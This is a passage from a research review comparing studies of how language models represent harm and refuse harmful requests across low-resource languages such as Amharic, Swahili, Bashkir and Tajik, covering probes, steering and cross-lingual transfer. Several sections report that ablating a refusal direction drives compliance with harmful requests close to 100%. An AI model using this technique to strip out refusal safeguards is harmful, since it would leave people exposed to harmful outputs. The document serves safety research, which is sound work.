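Aziz and colleagues describe this as a calibration problem, which could mean two things. If all the scores in a language are lower by the same amount, the model distinguishes harm as well as ever and only the threshold is wrong. If the harmful scores fall towards the harmless ones, the signal itself is weaker. The reported shift is mainly in the harmful scores, which points at least partly to a weaker signal. A moderately weaker signal can still be usable if the scores within each group vary little, but no threshold will work if the two groups overlap too much.

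Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, found a similar weakening in Sarvam-30B, an open model for English and the main Indian languages. They compared 100 harmful prompts with closely matched harmless ones in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. In the middle of the network, the English harmfulness direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.90 with those of the Indian languages. But the difference between harmful and harmless prompts was about 60 to 67% as large in the Indian languages as in English.

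### Moving the threshold with a few examples

If the calibration account is right, a few examples in the target language should help a lot. Aziz and colleagues built a simple classifier, which they call a gate, that labels a prompt harmful if its score along the pooled direction exceeds a cut-off. When they chose the cut-off using only high-resource languages, it was often badly placed for low-resource ones, especially in Qwen and Llama. Adding one or two examples each of harmful and harmless prompts in the target language was often enough to move it into a useful range.

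The worked example from the first section shows why so few examples can help. Harmful prompts in the other language score 1 on average and harmless ones −1, both well below the English threshold of 2. If the cut-off is instead set halfway between the scores of one randomly chosen harmful prompt and one randomly chosen harmless prompt, it catches on average about 95% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags about 5% of harmless ones.

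A new direction has thousands of components, so an estimate from two Khmer prompts would mostly reflect their topics rather than what makes them harmful. A cut-off is a single number, so it takes fewer examples to set. Aziz and colleagues confirmed that, with only a few examples, resetting the cut-off on the pooled direction usually worked better than computing a new direction from the same examples. The pooled direction must therefore already have carried most of the information the gate needed.

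They also built a gate from the separate directions of the ten high-resource languages, so it reads ten dimensions instead of one. At every budget above zero, it beat a randomly chosen direction calibrated on the same examples. In Gemma, calibrating on examples from one low-resource language worked almost as well for the others as for that language, which suggests the scores shift similarly in all six.

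The evidence is weaker for Llama. The F1 score, the usual measure of such a classifier, combines the share of harmful prompts it catches with the share of flagged prompts that are actually harmful. The ten-dimensional gate had an average F1 of 0.895 in Gemma, 0.815 in Qwen and 0.720 in Llama across all budgets, including the one with no examples. A gate that labelled every prompt harmful would score about 0.70 on a test set of 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. Llama's average therefore gives little reason for confidence in recalibration, though it may work well at larger budgets.

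The researchers chose the gate's cut-off, and it plays no part in how the model normally replies. Fixing the gate with a few examples shows that someone outside the model can read harm from its activations, but it does not show that the model's own refusals fail because of a misplaced threshold.

### Whether the model uses the information

A high AUC does not show that a model uses the harm information when it replies. In Amharic, the model might never use it, or it might use it but need a stronger signal. The steering experiments are meant to distinguish between these possibilities but only partly do so.

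Adding a direction supplies the signal from outside, so if the model then refuses, the later steps that turn the signal into a refusal must work in that language. This would be true even if the original prompt had produced no signal. Arditi and colleagues made models refuse harmless requests this way. The restored refusals in low-resource languages are therefore good evidence that the refusal mechanism still works, but they provide little evidence about whether the model had detected the harm.

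Kompella and Mahajan's version of this experiment, on Sarvam-30B, is more informative because they also steered harmless prompts. Adding the harmfulness direction at every step of the reply restored refusal for 65% of the harmful prompts that the model had answered in Indian languages, but caused refusal for only 4% of the harmless ones. A random direction of the same length restored refusal for about 13% of the harmful prompts. Since adding the same direction affected harmful and harmless prompts so differently, the model must have already distinguished them, and the distinction must have influenced its reply. This is the best evidence for the view that models detect harm without acting on it. However, it comes from languages that the model's developers specifically targeted, and may not extend to languages such as Amharic or Khmer in models trained on little text in them.

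The same study also casts doubt on the idea that a model refuses whenever its harmfulness score passes a threshold. If the score decided whether Sarvam-30B refused, the prompts it refused should have very different scores from those it answered. The two groups differed by at most 0.95 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.75. The change in activations that accompanied a refusal was almost perpendicular to the harmfulness direction at every layer. Zhao and colleagues had already found that the harmfulness and refusal directions are largely separate in English. So a harmful prompt may have a high enough score and still not trigger a refusal, for reasons that adjusting the score would not reveal.

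Ivanova found signs of this in Qwen2.5-14B. Adding the English direction cut compliance with harmful requests from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, but only from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. Adding the direction more strongly might have restored more refusals, but it could also have made the model refuse ordinary requests, and her test used only harmful ones.

### Prompts that stay unrefused

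Aziz and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on where the process fails. Their repair method adds the pooled direction only when the gate labels a prompt harmful, so when a harmful prompt still gets an answer, they can tell whether the gate missed it or the model answered despite the added direction. For this test they calibrated the gate with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each low-resource language.

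The three models fail at different steps. In Gemma, the gate had missed 93.7% of the harmful prompts that the model still did not refuse, so better detection would fix nearly all of these failures. In Qwen, the gate had flagged 67.8% of such prompts, but the model answered anyway. Llama's failures were split evenly between the two types. Qwen and Llama each answered about a quarter of all the harmful low-resource prompts even though the gate had flagged them and the method had added the direction. Gemma did so for fewer than 1%.

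Qwen's results also vary by language, so a single account of "low-resource languages" does not fit even this one model. In Amharic, the gate labelled 83.6% of harmful prompts as harmful, but in more than half of all cases the model still did not refuse after the gate flagged the prompt and the method added the direction. In Burmese, 89% of the remaining failures were prompts that the gate had missed.

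Some of the failures after the push may be due to its strength, which Aziz and colleagues set using scores from the high-resource languages and did not tune for each target language. They also found that the prompts the model still failed to refuse tended to lie closer to the gate's cut-off than those the method corrected, which suggests that weak or ambiguous signals play a role. But it is hard to explain by calibration alone why the model still answers a prompt after the gate classifies it correctly and the push is applied. Something later in the model must also work less well in these languages.

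This would still count as a failure to act, so it weakens the paper's calibration account more than its title. The paper's introduction says that refusal failures across the 23 languages "are not failures of harmfulness representation", but its conclusion says only that a complete absence of harm information cannot explain many of them. The evidence supports only this weaker claim.

### Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

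Even the AUC results depend on which prompts the models had to tell apart, and the harmful and harmless prompts in PolyRefuse may differ in style as well as in harm. Such tests can be misleading. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), classifiers trained on activations identified malicious prompts with over 98% accuracy on data like their training data, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on other datasets.

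Aziz and colleagues also tested their gate on harmful prompts from other sources. With Gemma, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on harmful and on harmless prompts) was 0.933 on MultiJail and 0.902 on IndoSafety, a set of prompts in Indonesian and related languages that native speakers wrote or edited. This makes it less likely that the gate relies only on the wording of one collection of attacks. But the harmless prompts still came from PolyRefuse, so differences in style between the harmful and harmless prompts could have helped the gate tell them apart.

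Balani and Panda (2026) tested this objection across languages in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*. They trained probes on English activations from Qwen2.5-7B and applied them to nine other languages. In the easy version, the harmful prompts came from AdvBench, one of the collections behind PolyRefuse, and the harmless ones from Alpaca. Prompt length alone separated the two with an AUC of 0.688. The hard version used XSTest, which includes harmless requests worded like harmful ones, such as how to "kill" a computer process. On XSTest, length was barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.534.

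On the easy version, the probes did about as well as Aziz and colleagues' results would suggest, with an AUC of 0.991 in Swahili and 0.977 in Amharic. On the hard version, French stayed at 0.993, but Swahili fell to 0.786, Telugu to 0.791 and Amharic to 0.561, which is close to guessing. A second model, Aya-Expanse-8B, showed much the same pattern. Poor translation does not seem to fully explain these drops. Back-translation scores were almost identical for Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese, yet AUC fell by 0.208 in Telugu, compared with 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese.

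The study has weaknesses. It describes the 200 harmful XSTest prompts as "safe requests", presumably by mistake, since XSTest labels them unsafe. Balani and Panda used English-trained probes instead of the pooled direction, so they did not test the gate itself. When an English probe fails in Amharic, the harm information may be missing, or it may lie along a direction that the probe did not learn.

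Probes trained separately in each language can help answer that last question. Ifebi and colleagues trained such probes on their matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. The probes' AUC was at least 0.85 through most of the network for Swahili, Hindi, Turkish and Indonesian, even where the models often complied with harmful prompts. For Yoruba and Zulu, it approached chance in the late layers. Oppong and colleagues, who studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, are even more pessimistic about what still works outside English.

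These results matter most for Amharic, which had looked like the clearest case of a model detecting harm without acting on it. Qwen refused only 4.4% of harmful Amharic requests, while the gate flagged 83.6% of them. But if Qwen's activations barely distinguish harmful Amharic requests from harmless ones with similar wording, the gate may have been responding to the style of attack prompts. Swahili is a better example, because Qwen refused only 22.9% of harmful Swahili requests, and an English-trained probe still separated harmful from harmless prompts well above chance on the harder Swahili set.

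## The view that transfer breaks down in the least-resourced languages

According to both accounts described so far, a direction computed from English, or from several well-resourced languages, should keep much of its effectiveness in other languages. Oppong and colleagues dispute this for Twi (a language of Ghana), Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, where they find that very little of the English refusal signal remains. Ivanova proposes a different limit, which concerns the languages a direction is computed from. In these results, the English direction controls refusal in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, but directions computed from Bashkir and Tajik prompts work much less well, even in their own languages.

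If Oppong and colleagues are right, a safeguard built on an English direction has almost no signal to use in Twi. If Ivanova is right, the English direction is still the best one available for Bashkir, and replacing it with one computed from Bashkir prompts would make the safeguard worse.

### LoDNA and the retained component

Oppong and colleagues built LoDNA, a set of harmful prompts in the four African languages, by extending Do-Not-Answer, an English collection of questions that a responsible model should decline. Each prompt has a literal translation of the English and an adapted version with wording and context that would be natural to local speakers. The researchers, who are native speakers or know the cultures well, did the adaptation themselves. This is an improvement on most of the other multilingual evidence, which relies on Google Translate.

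They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, another open model. In each model, they computed the difference in means between unsafe and safe prompts at layer 16, about halfway through. This gave an English vector, r_E, and a vector for each African language, r_L. The retained component measures how much of the English vector reappears in the other language:

retained component = (r_L · r_E) / ‖r_E‖² = cos(r_L, r_E) × ‖r_L‖ / ‖r_E‖

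At 100%, going from safe to unsafe prompts moves the activations as far along the English direction as it does in English, and at 0% it doesn't move them along that direction at all.

The retained component was below 10% for nearly every combination of language and model. The clear exception was Swahili on Llama, at about 27%. By comparison, Kompella and Mahajan report a cosine of about 0.90 and a relative length of 60 to 67% for Indian languages in Sarvam-30B, which would give a retained component of 54 to 60%. Oppong and colleagues conclude that their results are strong evidence against a universal representation of harm, at least in these four languages.

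The cosines between English and the African languages were mostly near zero, so the low retained components come mainly from the angle between the vectors, not their length. A retained component of 10% can come from a vector as long as the English one but nearly perpendicular to it, which would suggest that the model represents harm differently in that language. It can also come from a vector that points almost the same way but is only about a tenth as long, which would suggest a weak version of the same signal.

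But the choice of safe prompts could have produced much of that angle. The English safe prompts came from a dataset of safe and unsafe prompts. The safe text in Twi came from a collection of English–Twi translations, and the safe text in the other three languages came from versions of Aya, a multilingual instruction dataset. Subtracting the safe average from the unsafe one captures both harm and any other differences between the two sets of prompts, which vary by language. The angle between two languages' vectors could therefore be large even if the model represented harm identically in both. PolyRefuse avoids this problem by using the same harmful and harmless prompts in every language.

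A control language would help show how much the mismatch matters. Oppong and colleagues say the ideal control would be a moderately resourced language with good safety training, and that no such language exists for open models of this size. Arabic seems to qualify, at least on Llama-3.1-8B, which complied with only 6.1% of harmful Arabic requests in tests by Wang and colleagues. If Arabic also retained less than 10% when compared in the same way, the low figures for Twi and Hausa would be weak evidence about those languages in particular.

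### What the localised prompts show

The models represent the literal and localised versions of the prompts almost identically, with a cosine similarity of 0.95 to 0.996, and localised prompts matched the English direction about as poorly as literal ones. This rules out the explanation that the match with English is weak because literal translations sound unnatural, and that the models would recognise the harm if speakers phrased the request in their own way.

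Oppong and colleagues go further and suggest that the models encode the harmful concepts but do not route them to the refusal mechanism. This seems close to the view of Aziz and colleagues, who also blame a failure to act on the harm signal, although the two groups disagree about whether that signal lies along a shared direction. However, high similarity between the activations for two versions of a prompt doesn't establish that the models encode harm. The versions are in the same language, ask for the same thing and often share most of their words, so a model that understood neither could still give them nearly identical activations. In one Swahili request for help with opening a fake bank account, for example, the only change is from "bandia" to "feki", both of which mean "fake".

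The replies suggest that poor understanding is a serious problem. A harmfulness direction can't do much if the model can't interpret the request. Native speakers read the models' outputs and found repetition, invented content and replies in the wrong language. Asked in Twi for an offensive joke, Qwen answered in French that the question seemed to be in Wolof, a language of Senegal. It answered one of the Amharic prompts in Chinese, and Mistral's Amharic reply contained strings that were not real words.

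The main example of a model that understands a harmful request but fails to refuse it is also doubtful. Mistral agreed to the localised version of a Swahili request for help finding a buyer for stolen goods. According to the paper's main text, it clearly understood the language and the intent. But according to the note beside the example, Mistral had only a limited understanding of the localised version and failed to understand the literal one. Its reply to the literal version is mostly confused text about Google Translate.

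### Geometry without intervention

Oppong and colleagues didn't steer or ablate anything, and they describe their evidence as correlational. To study the models' behaviour, they calculated the probability that a model would produce any of a list of standard refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or the Swahili "Samahani". They didn't count refusals because they consider automatic judges unreliable in these languages. This probability averaged 1.05% for literal prompts and 1.15% for localised ones.

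The researchers interpret this as a failure to begin a refusal in over 98.8% of cases, which overstates the result. The measure counts only the exact phrases on the list, and a model can refuse in many other ways. For example, Llama's Swahili reply to the request about the fake bank account began "Sina uwezo" ("I am not able"), and the researchers judged it safe. Such a reply counts towards the total only if its opening is on the list. The probabilities are therefore not refusal rates, though they may well reflect a serious safety problem.

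The refusal probabilities also give no sign that languages closer to the English direction produce more refusals. For literal prompts, the average across models was 3.57% in Hausa, but only 0.23% in Twi, 0.22% in Swahili and 0.18% in Amharic. Swahili was far below Hausa even though it had the highest retained component, on Llama. However, averaging over several models could hide a relationship within Llama.

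The researchers also trained probes on English and applied them to the African languages. On Mistral, the probe classified harmful Swahili prompts as unsafe with fairly high confidence, although the Swahili vector had a negative cosine with the English one. Oppong and colleagues take this to mean that the prompts activate broad features of unsafe text without matching the English refusal direction. The probe could also be labeling Swahili text in general as unsafe, so its confidence on harmful prompts is informative only when compared with its confidence on harmless prompts in the same language.

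Intervention experiments suggest that an English direction can affect replies even in languages whose own vectors look unrelated to it. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* reports that steering with the English direction restored refusal in Hausa but failed in Arabic. Its tests included versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. These results are consistent with the geometric measurements, because steering adds a signal that the Hausa prompt may never have produced. The English direction may therefore still be useful in a language where the retained component is near zero.

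### Extending PolyRefuse to Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Ivanova did intervene on the models, and her study starts from a gap in the work of Wang and colleagues, who say that transfer does not depend on how well resourced a language is. Yoruba is the only language they tested that she considers truly low-resource, and the models rarely refuse in it, so it is hard to tell whether Yoruba works poorly as a source language because it has little training text or because the models have little safety behaviour in it.

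Her three languages help separate these explanations. Belarusian is closely related to Russian, Bashkir is a Turkic language spoken mainly in Russia, and Tajik is closely related to Persian but written in Cyrillic. She translated the PolyRefuse prompts with Google's translation service and repeated the procedure on Qwen2.5-14B. The model complied with 24.7% of harmful requests in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. All three languages are low-resource, but the model refused most harmful requests in Belarusian, perhaps because much of what it learned in Russian carries over.

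The translations are a weak point because Ivanova checked them using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian rather than of the target languages. She is least confident about Bashkir. If a translation loses the harmful part of a request, a harmless answer is counted as compliance with a harmful request, and the measured compliance rate will be too high. Such errors could explain some of the gap between Belarusian and the other two languages.

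### Compliance close to the ceiling

To test transfer, Ivanova computed a direction from each of four languages, ablated it, and measured compliance in all four. The table shows the compliance rate after each ablation, with the normalised effect Δ in brackets. Δ is the rise in compliance divided by the largest rise possible. The English baseline of about 5% follows from the Δ she reports for the Bashkir direction in English.

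| Direction computed from | English prompts | Belarusian prompts | Bashkir prompts | Tajik prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | about 5% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% (1.00) | 99.8% (1.00) | 97.7% (0.81) | 99.1% (0.89) |
| Belarusian | 93.2% (0.93) | 95.5% (0.94) | 89.5% (0.13) | 96.5% (0.56) |
| Bashkir | 5.9% (0.01) | 43.9% (0.25) | 72.2% (−1.30) | 84.6% (−0.93) |
| Tajik | 33.2% (0.30) | 71.9% (0.63) | 88.6% (0.06) | 92.0% (0.00) |

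The raw percentages are misleading for Bashkir and Tajik. The model complied with 92.0% of harmful Tajik requests both before and after ablation of the Tajik direction, so the high rate after ablation is not evidence that ablation removed refusal. Δ corrects for this ceiling effect.

If every reply is either a refusal or compliance, Δ is the net share of the original refusals that the ablation removes. For the English direction in Bashkir:

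Δ = (0.977 − 0.879) / (1 − 0.879) = 0.098 / 0.121 ≈ 0.81

On the 572 test prompts in Bashkir, the model's refusals fell from about 69 to 13, so a rise of less than 10 percentage points reflects the loss of about four-fifths of its refusals.

The result for the Bashkir direction in its own language is stranger:

Δ = (0.722 − 0.879) / (1 − 0.879) = −0.157 / 0.121 ≈ −1.30

Ablating the direction more than doubled the number of refusals, from about 69 to 159, so it does not function as a refusal direction. The ablation may have removed something the model needs to understand or answer Bashkir requests, but the compliance rates alone cannot confirm this.

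The figure of −1.30 also exaggerates the change, because the formula divides by how far compliance could have risen, even though it fell. Compliance in Bashkir fell by 15.7 points out of a possible 87.9, or about 18%. The negative values in the table show that an ablation increased refusal, but their sizes cannot be compared with those of the positive values.

Some of the positive values are also imprecise because there were few refusals. Ivanova gives 95% confidence intervals for the compliance rates. If the baseline is treated as exact, her interval for the English direction in Bashkir corresponds to a normalised effect of about 0.71 to 0.90, which is clearly large. For the Belarusian direction in Bashkir, the range is about −0.08 to 0.35, which is compatible with no effect.

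### Good targets and poor sources

The table shows that refusal directions transfer much better from English to Tajik and Bashkir than from those languages to English. The English direction removed 89% of refusals in Tajik, while the Tajik direction removed about 30% of those in English. For Bashkir, the figures were 81% and 1%. A direction from another language can therefore control refusal in a language that is itself a poor source of directions.

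A bad estimate could explain this, as it probably does for Yoruba. Wang and colleagues' procedure needs 160 harmful prompts that the model leans towards refusing. Qwen refuses so few harmful requests in Bashkir that finding 160 would take about 1,300 harmful prompts.

The results of applying the English direction to Bashkir support this explanation. Ivanova extracted the English direction at layer 30, where its cosine similarity with the Bashkir direction was about −0.01. Yet ablating the English direction removed most of the refusals in Bashkir. The direction that controls refusal in Bashkir is therefore largely the English one, and the calculation from Bashkir prompts failed to find it. A general loss of ability could also reduce refusals, but that is less likely here because the English direction worked consistently across all four languages.

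This is also a problem for the conclusion that Oppong and colleagues draw from near-zero cosines. They studied other languages and smaller models, so Hausa or Twi could still be different. But a low cosine between the English vector and another language's may mean either that the English direction plays no part in that language or that the other language's vector is a bad estimate, and only an intervention can distinguish the two.

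Belarusian shows that a language can be a good source without abundant training text. The direction found in Belarusian removed 93% of refusals in English and 94% in Belarusian itself. Ivanova concludes that transfer depends on how reliably the model refuses in the source language, and that it weakens gradually. The Yoruba results of Wang and colleagues also fit this conclusion. But Ivanova is too generous in saying that the Belarusian direction works about as well as the English one on the other target languages, since it removed only about 13% of refusals in Bashkir and 56% in Tajik.

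### The Tajik direction in Belarusian

Ivanova also says that directions from languages in which the model rarely refuses "fail to reliably modulate refusal behavior on any target tested", once ceiling effects are taken into account. Her own table contains a clear exception. Ablating the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 24.7% to 71.9%:

Δ = (0.719 − 0.247) / (1 − 0.247) = 0.472 / 0.753 ≈ 0.63

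The ceiling can't explain this, because compliance in Belarusian had plenty of room to rise. Sampling error can't explain it either, because the confidence interval for compliance after the ablation runs from 68.2% to 75.5%. The Tajik direction also removed about 30% of refusals in English, and the Bashkir direction removed about 25% of refusals in Belarusian. Only applying the Bashkir direction in English had practically no effect.

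The summary could easily lead a reader to think that the Tajik direction does nothing, when it removes most of the model's refusals in Belarusian. According to the paper's discussion, these directions change raw compliance substantially on some targets. The word "reliably" makes the summary partly defensible, since the effects vary a great deal between targets. It would be more accurate to say that the Tajik direction has a partial effect where the model often refuses, and no clear effect in Bashkir or Tajik, where there are few refusals left to remove.

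The Tajik vector may contain part of the shared refusal direction mixed with noise. That would explain why it works better in Belarusian and English than in a language where a change can show up in only a few dozen refusals. Ablating it may instead disrupt the model more generally, as one unsuitable difference vector did in Wang and colleagues' tests. Ablating several unrelated vectors of the same kind in Belarusian would show how much of the Tajik effect is specific to refusal.

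### Adding the English direction, and looking at other layers

The addition results support the idea that the English direction transfers only partly to these languages. Adding it nearly eliminated compliance in Belarusian, but in Bashkir and Tajik the model refused only about 53% of the requests it had previously answered. Wang and colleagues reported a similar figure, about 52%, for Yoruba on Gemma-2-9B.

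Ablating the English direction removed more than 80% of refusals in Bashkir and Tajik, which suggests that the few refusals the model does produce in these languages depend on that direction. Adding more of it, at least at the strength used, didn't trigger a refusal in many other cases. These results are compatible because a signal can be necessary for refusal without being sufficient.

Ivanova found a match between Bashkir and English around layers 35 to 40, and another between Tajik and English around layers 20 to 25. She concludes that a signal related to refusal exists in both Bashkir and Tajik, but at a different depth than in English.

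This could plausibly explain why the Bashkir direction performed poorly, but it needs a direct test. She searched many layers and five token positions, so the highest similarity she found would tend to be above zero even if the underlying similarity were weak. A direction taken from layers 35 to 40 might control refusal in Bashkir better than the one she used, or it might resemble the English direction without influencing the reply any more. Extracting new directions at those layers and ablating them would show which is true. All of these results come from one model, so the layer numbers in particular may not apply to others.

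### How preference tuning affects separation

A model's safety behaviour comes partly from preference tuning, in which developers train it towards replies that people have judged better. If most of those judgements concern English replies, tuning might separate harmful from harmless text in English but do little in other languages. Verma and Bharadwaj tested this in *The Hidden Space of Safety* (2025) by comparing models before and after tuning.

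They took final-layer activations for 5,000 sentences, half of them toxic, in each of four languages. They then reduced the activations to their ten main dimensions of variation and calculated silhouette scores for the toxic and non-toxic groups. The table shows the scores before and after tuning. Llama-Guard-3 is a safety classifier that Meta built from Llama-3.1, and the others are chat models.

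| Model | English | Hindi | Chinese | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.014 → 0.543 | 0.136 → 0.304 | 0.002 → 0.088 | 0.047 → 0.283 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.133 → 0.315 | 0.017 → 0.105 | 0.010 → 0.014 | 0.048 → 0.063 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.027 → 0.316 | 0.231 → 0.225 | 0.003 → 0.014 | 0.041 → 0.123 |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 0.027 → 0.297 | 0.231 → 0.146 | 0.003 → 0.092 | 0.041 → 0.170 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.057 → 0.254 | 0.210 → 0.088 | 0.005 → 0.017 | 0.030 → 0.103 |
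| Gemma-3-12B | 0.075 → 0.391 | 0.239 → 0.179 | 0.004 → 0.036 | 0.040 → 0.129 |

After tuning, separation increased in English in every model, and by more than in any other language. It also increased in German and Chinese, but often only slightly. In Hindi, it fell in four of the six models, including the safety classifier, though only very slightly in Llama-3.1. A second measure, based on how much the two groups overlap, also fell in Hindi in those four models. Each comparison uses the same sentences before and after tuning, so differences between the languages' datasets cannot explain the direction of these changes.

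Those differences make it unwise to compare languages directly. Before tuning, most models separated toxic from non-toxic sentences better in Hindi than in English, which probably has more to do with the Hindi sentences than with how well the models represent toxicity. Verma and Bharadwaj also ran a harder test with sentence pairs in which the non-toxic version was a light edit of the toxic one. In Llama-2, the English pairs remained meaningfully separated, but the Hindi pairs showed no clear separation before or after tuning. Balani and Panda found a similar contrast between English and some other languages when harmless prompts resembled harmful ones.

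The study is only indirect evidence about the least-resourced languages. Verma and Bharadwaj describe Hindi, Chinese and German as medium-resource, and Chinese is among the best-resourced languages on other measures. The low scores for Chinese suggest that the effect of tuning depends on more than the amount of training text. Toxic sentences also differ from harmful requests, and a model can evidently refuse harmful requests even if it separates toxic text poorly. In Chinese, Llama-3.1-8B has a silhouette score of only 0.014 on this test, yet Wang and colleagues found that it refused or otherwise did not comply with about 88% of harmful requests.

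*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability* (2026) offers more direct evidence about harmful requests. It reports that harmful prompts lie closer to harmless ones in low-resource languages than in English, and that the size of this difference from English correlated strongly with the success of attacks. When the researchers used the difference to guide the training of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the attack success rate in low-resource languages fell to nearly zero.

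This supports Wang and colleagues' weak-separation account, even though their own silhouette scores for the same two models showed better separation in Yoruba than in German. The results may disagree because the measures differ. A silhouette score summarises both groups of prompts, whereas the newer work focuses on how far harmful prompts lie from the region that harmless ones occupy. In Guaraní, a language of Paraguay and neighbouring countries, even silhouette scores indicate a breakdown, with Ifebi and colleagues finding values near or below zero throughout all three models they tested.

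## Why studies of the same languages reach opposite conclusions

Two studies of Swahili and Amharic in Qwen2.5-7B seem to contradict each other. Oppong and colleagues found that the vectors from harmless to harmful prompts in Swahili and Amharic were almost perpendicular to the English one, with cosines of −0.02 and −0.04. Aziz and colleagues found that a direction pooled from ten well-resourced languages ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones far better than chance in both languages. A short calculation suggests that these results are incompatible, even though one concerns an angle and the other a ranking.

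### How the cosine limits the AUC

Let u be a unit direction from English or another source language, and let r be the difference in means in the target language. A prompt's score is its projection on u, so the gap between the average harmful score and the average harmless score is:

gap = r · u = ‖r‖ × cos(r, u)

Dividing the gap by σ, the standard deviation of the scores within each group, gives the d in the earlier formula for bell-curve scores:

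AUC = Φ(d / √2), where d = ‖r‖ × cos(r, u) / σ

When the cosine is zero, the gap is also zero and the direction ranks prompts no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.5. A negative cosine pushes the AUC below 0.5. Extreme outliers could cause exceptions in both cases.

A small positive cosine, by contrast, can still allow good detection. Activations have thousands of dimensions, so r can be many times longer than the spread of scores along any one direction. If r is 30 times as long as σ, a cosine of only 0.05 gives a d of 1.5 and an AUC of about 0.86. The cosine of 0.14 that Oppong and colleagues found for Twi in Qwen is therefore compatible with good detection.

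Their figures for Swahili and Amharic conflict with the results of Aziz and colleagues. In English, the average harmful prompt scores about 18 units higher than the average harmless one, but in Swahili and Amharic the gap is about −0.2, which is practically zero. If Aziz and colleagues had used the same prompts and the same direction, they should have found an AUC close to 0.5. Some difference between the two set-ups must explain the conflict.

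### Explanations that probably fail

Both groups used the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, so the model is not why they reached opposite conclusions. The choice of layer is also unlikely to be the reason. Oppong and colleagues took activations from layer 16 and Aziz and colleagues from layer 15, and neighbouring layers usually hold similar information because each layer adds to the residual stream. The layer could matter more in Llama, where the two groups used layers 16 and 10.

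Wang and colleagues filter out harmful prompts that the model is more likely to answer than refuse, which would leave very few Amharic prompts for Qwen. Neither of the two conflicting studies describes such a filter, so it can't explain their disagreement, but it does make their results harder to compare with those of Wang and colleagues.

Pooling ten languages is not necessary for a high AUC. Balani and Panda trained probes only on English activations from the same model, and these probes also separated easily distinguished prompts almost perfectly in both languages. However, they used logistic regression, which can find a better direction than a difference in means, so pooling may still help.

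The difference in translation quality should have made the disagreement smaller. Aziz and colleagues used uncorrected Google Translate output, while Oppong and colleagues used prompts corrected by native speakers. A translation that loses the harmful part of a request should lower the AUC, yet Aziz and colleagues found the stronger signal.

The chat template is a more plausible explanation. Both groups used the final token, but Oppong and colleagues do not mention a template. A template ends every prompt with the same marker, whereas without one the final token belongs to the prompt itself and is often a question mark. If harmful prompts end in question marks and harmless ones in full stops, part of the difference vector may reflect punctuation. Rerunning both studies with and without the template would show how much it affects the results.

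### Harmless prompts can push the results in opposite directions

The choice of harmless prompts is the most likely explanation. A difference in means contains a part due to harm, h, and a part due to everything else that separates the two sets of prompts, such as topic, format and length. Suppose that the harm part is identical in English and Swahili, and call the remaining parts s₁ and s₂:

r₁ = h + s₁ (English)

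r₂ = h + s₂ (Swahili)

If s₁ and s₂ are perpendicular to h, the cosine between r₁ and r₂ is zero whenever:

s₁ · s₂ = −‖h‖²

For example, if s₁ and s₂ are each twice as long as h, a cosine of −0.25 between them reduces the cosine between r₁ and r₂ to zero, which hides the shared harm signal completely. If s₁ and s₂ are orthogonal, the cosine between r₁ and r₂ is 0.2.

Oppong and colleagues used a different source of harmless text for English than for the African languages, so s₁ and s₂ could easily differ. The English prompts apparently varied as well, because in Qwen the English vector is about 18% longer in the comparison with Swahili than in the comparison with Twi.

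The same design may inflate the similarity of 0.95 to 0.996 between their literal and localised prompts. They compared two difference vectors, both calculated by subtracting the same harmless average. If that average is far from the harmful questions, the two vectors will be similar almost regardless of how the localised prompts differ from the literal ones.

PolyRefuse has the opposite weakness. It uses the same prompts in every language, so any difference in style between the harmful commands and the harmless Alpaca tasks carries over from English to Swahili, making s₁ and s₂ similar. The cosine and AUC could then be high even if h were zero in Swahili. So unmatched harmless prompts can make transfer look too weak in one study and too strong in the other.

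Evidence from English suggests the style part can be large. Balani and Panda cite Schwarz (2026), who found that a difference-in-means classifier had an AUC of at least 0.996 when harmful and harmless prompts came from separate sources. When the harmless prompts matched the harmful ones in topic and form, the AUC fell to between 0.59 and 0.69.

Balani and Panda's own tests extend this finding to other languages. For Qwen on the harder prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the AUC was 0.725 to 0.843 in Swahili and 0.496 to 0.601 in Amharic, where it includes chance (0.5). These figures lie between the two conflicting results. They suggest some of the English signal carries over to Swahili, and that the strong result for Amharic may depend largely on easy harmless prompts.

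The drop may be partly due to a change of layer, because Balani and Panda chose the best English layer separately for each version of the test. In Qwen, this was layer 13 for the easy prompts and layer 23 for the hard ones. Both conflicting studies used layers close to 13, which may be too early to represent the subtler differences between harmful and harmless requests.

The reason Amharic does so badly is also unclear. Balani and Panda used a small translation model, and Amharic had the lowest translation score of their nine languages. Qwen also splits Amharic into about five tokens for each word of the English original, and Oppong and colleagues suspect that this kind of splitting distorts their own measurements. Once Balani and Panda controlled for translation quality and token count, a language's resource level no longer significantly predicted its drop in AUC. But Hindi needs slightly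 more tokens than Amharic in Qwen and lost only 0.069, so splitting cannot fully explain Amharic's result.

### Questions and commands

The harmful prompts differ too. Oppong and colleagues used Do-Not-Answer, which consists of questions, while PolyRefuse consists mainly of commands. *False Sense of Security* shows how much this could matter even within English. The researchers trained a classifier on Qwen2.5-7B's activations for harmful questions from ForbiddenQuestions and harmless tasks from Alpaca. The classifier was 99.4% accurate on new prompts from the same sources but recognised only 1.5% of the harmful commands in AdvBench.

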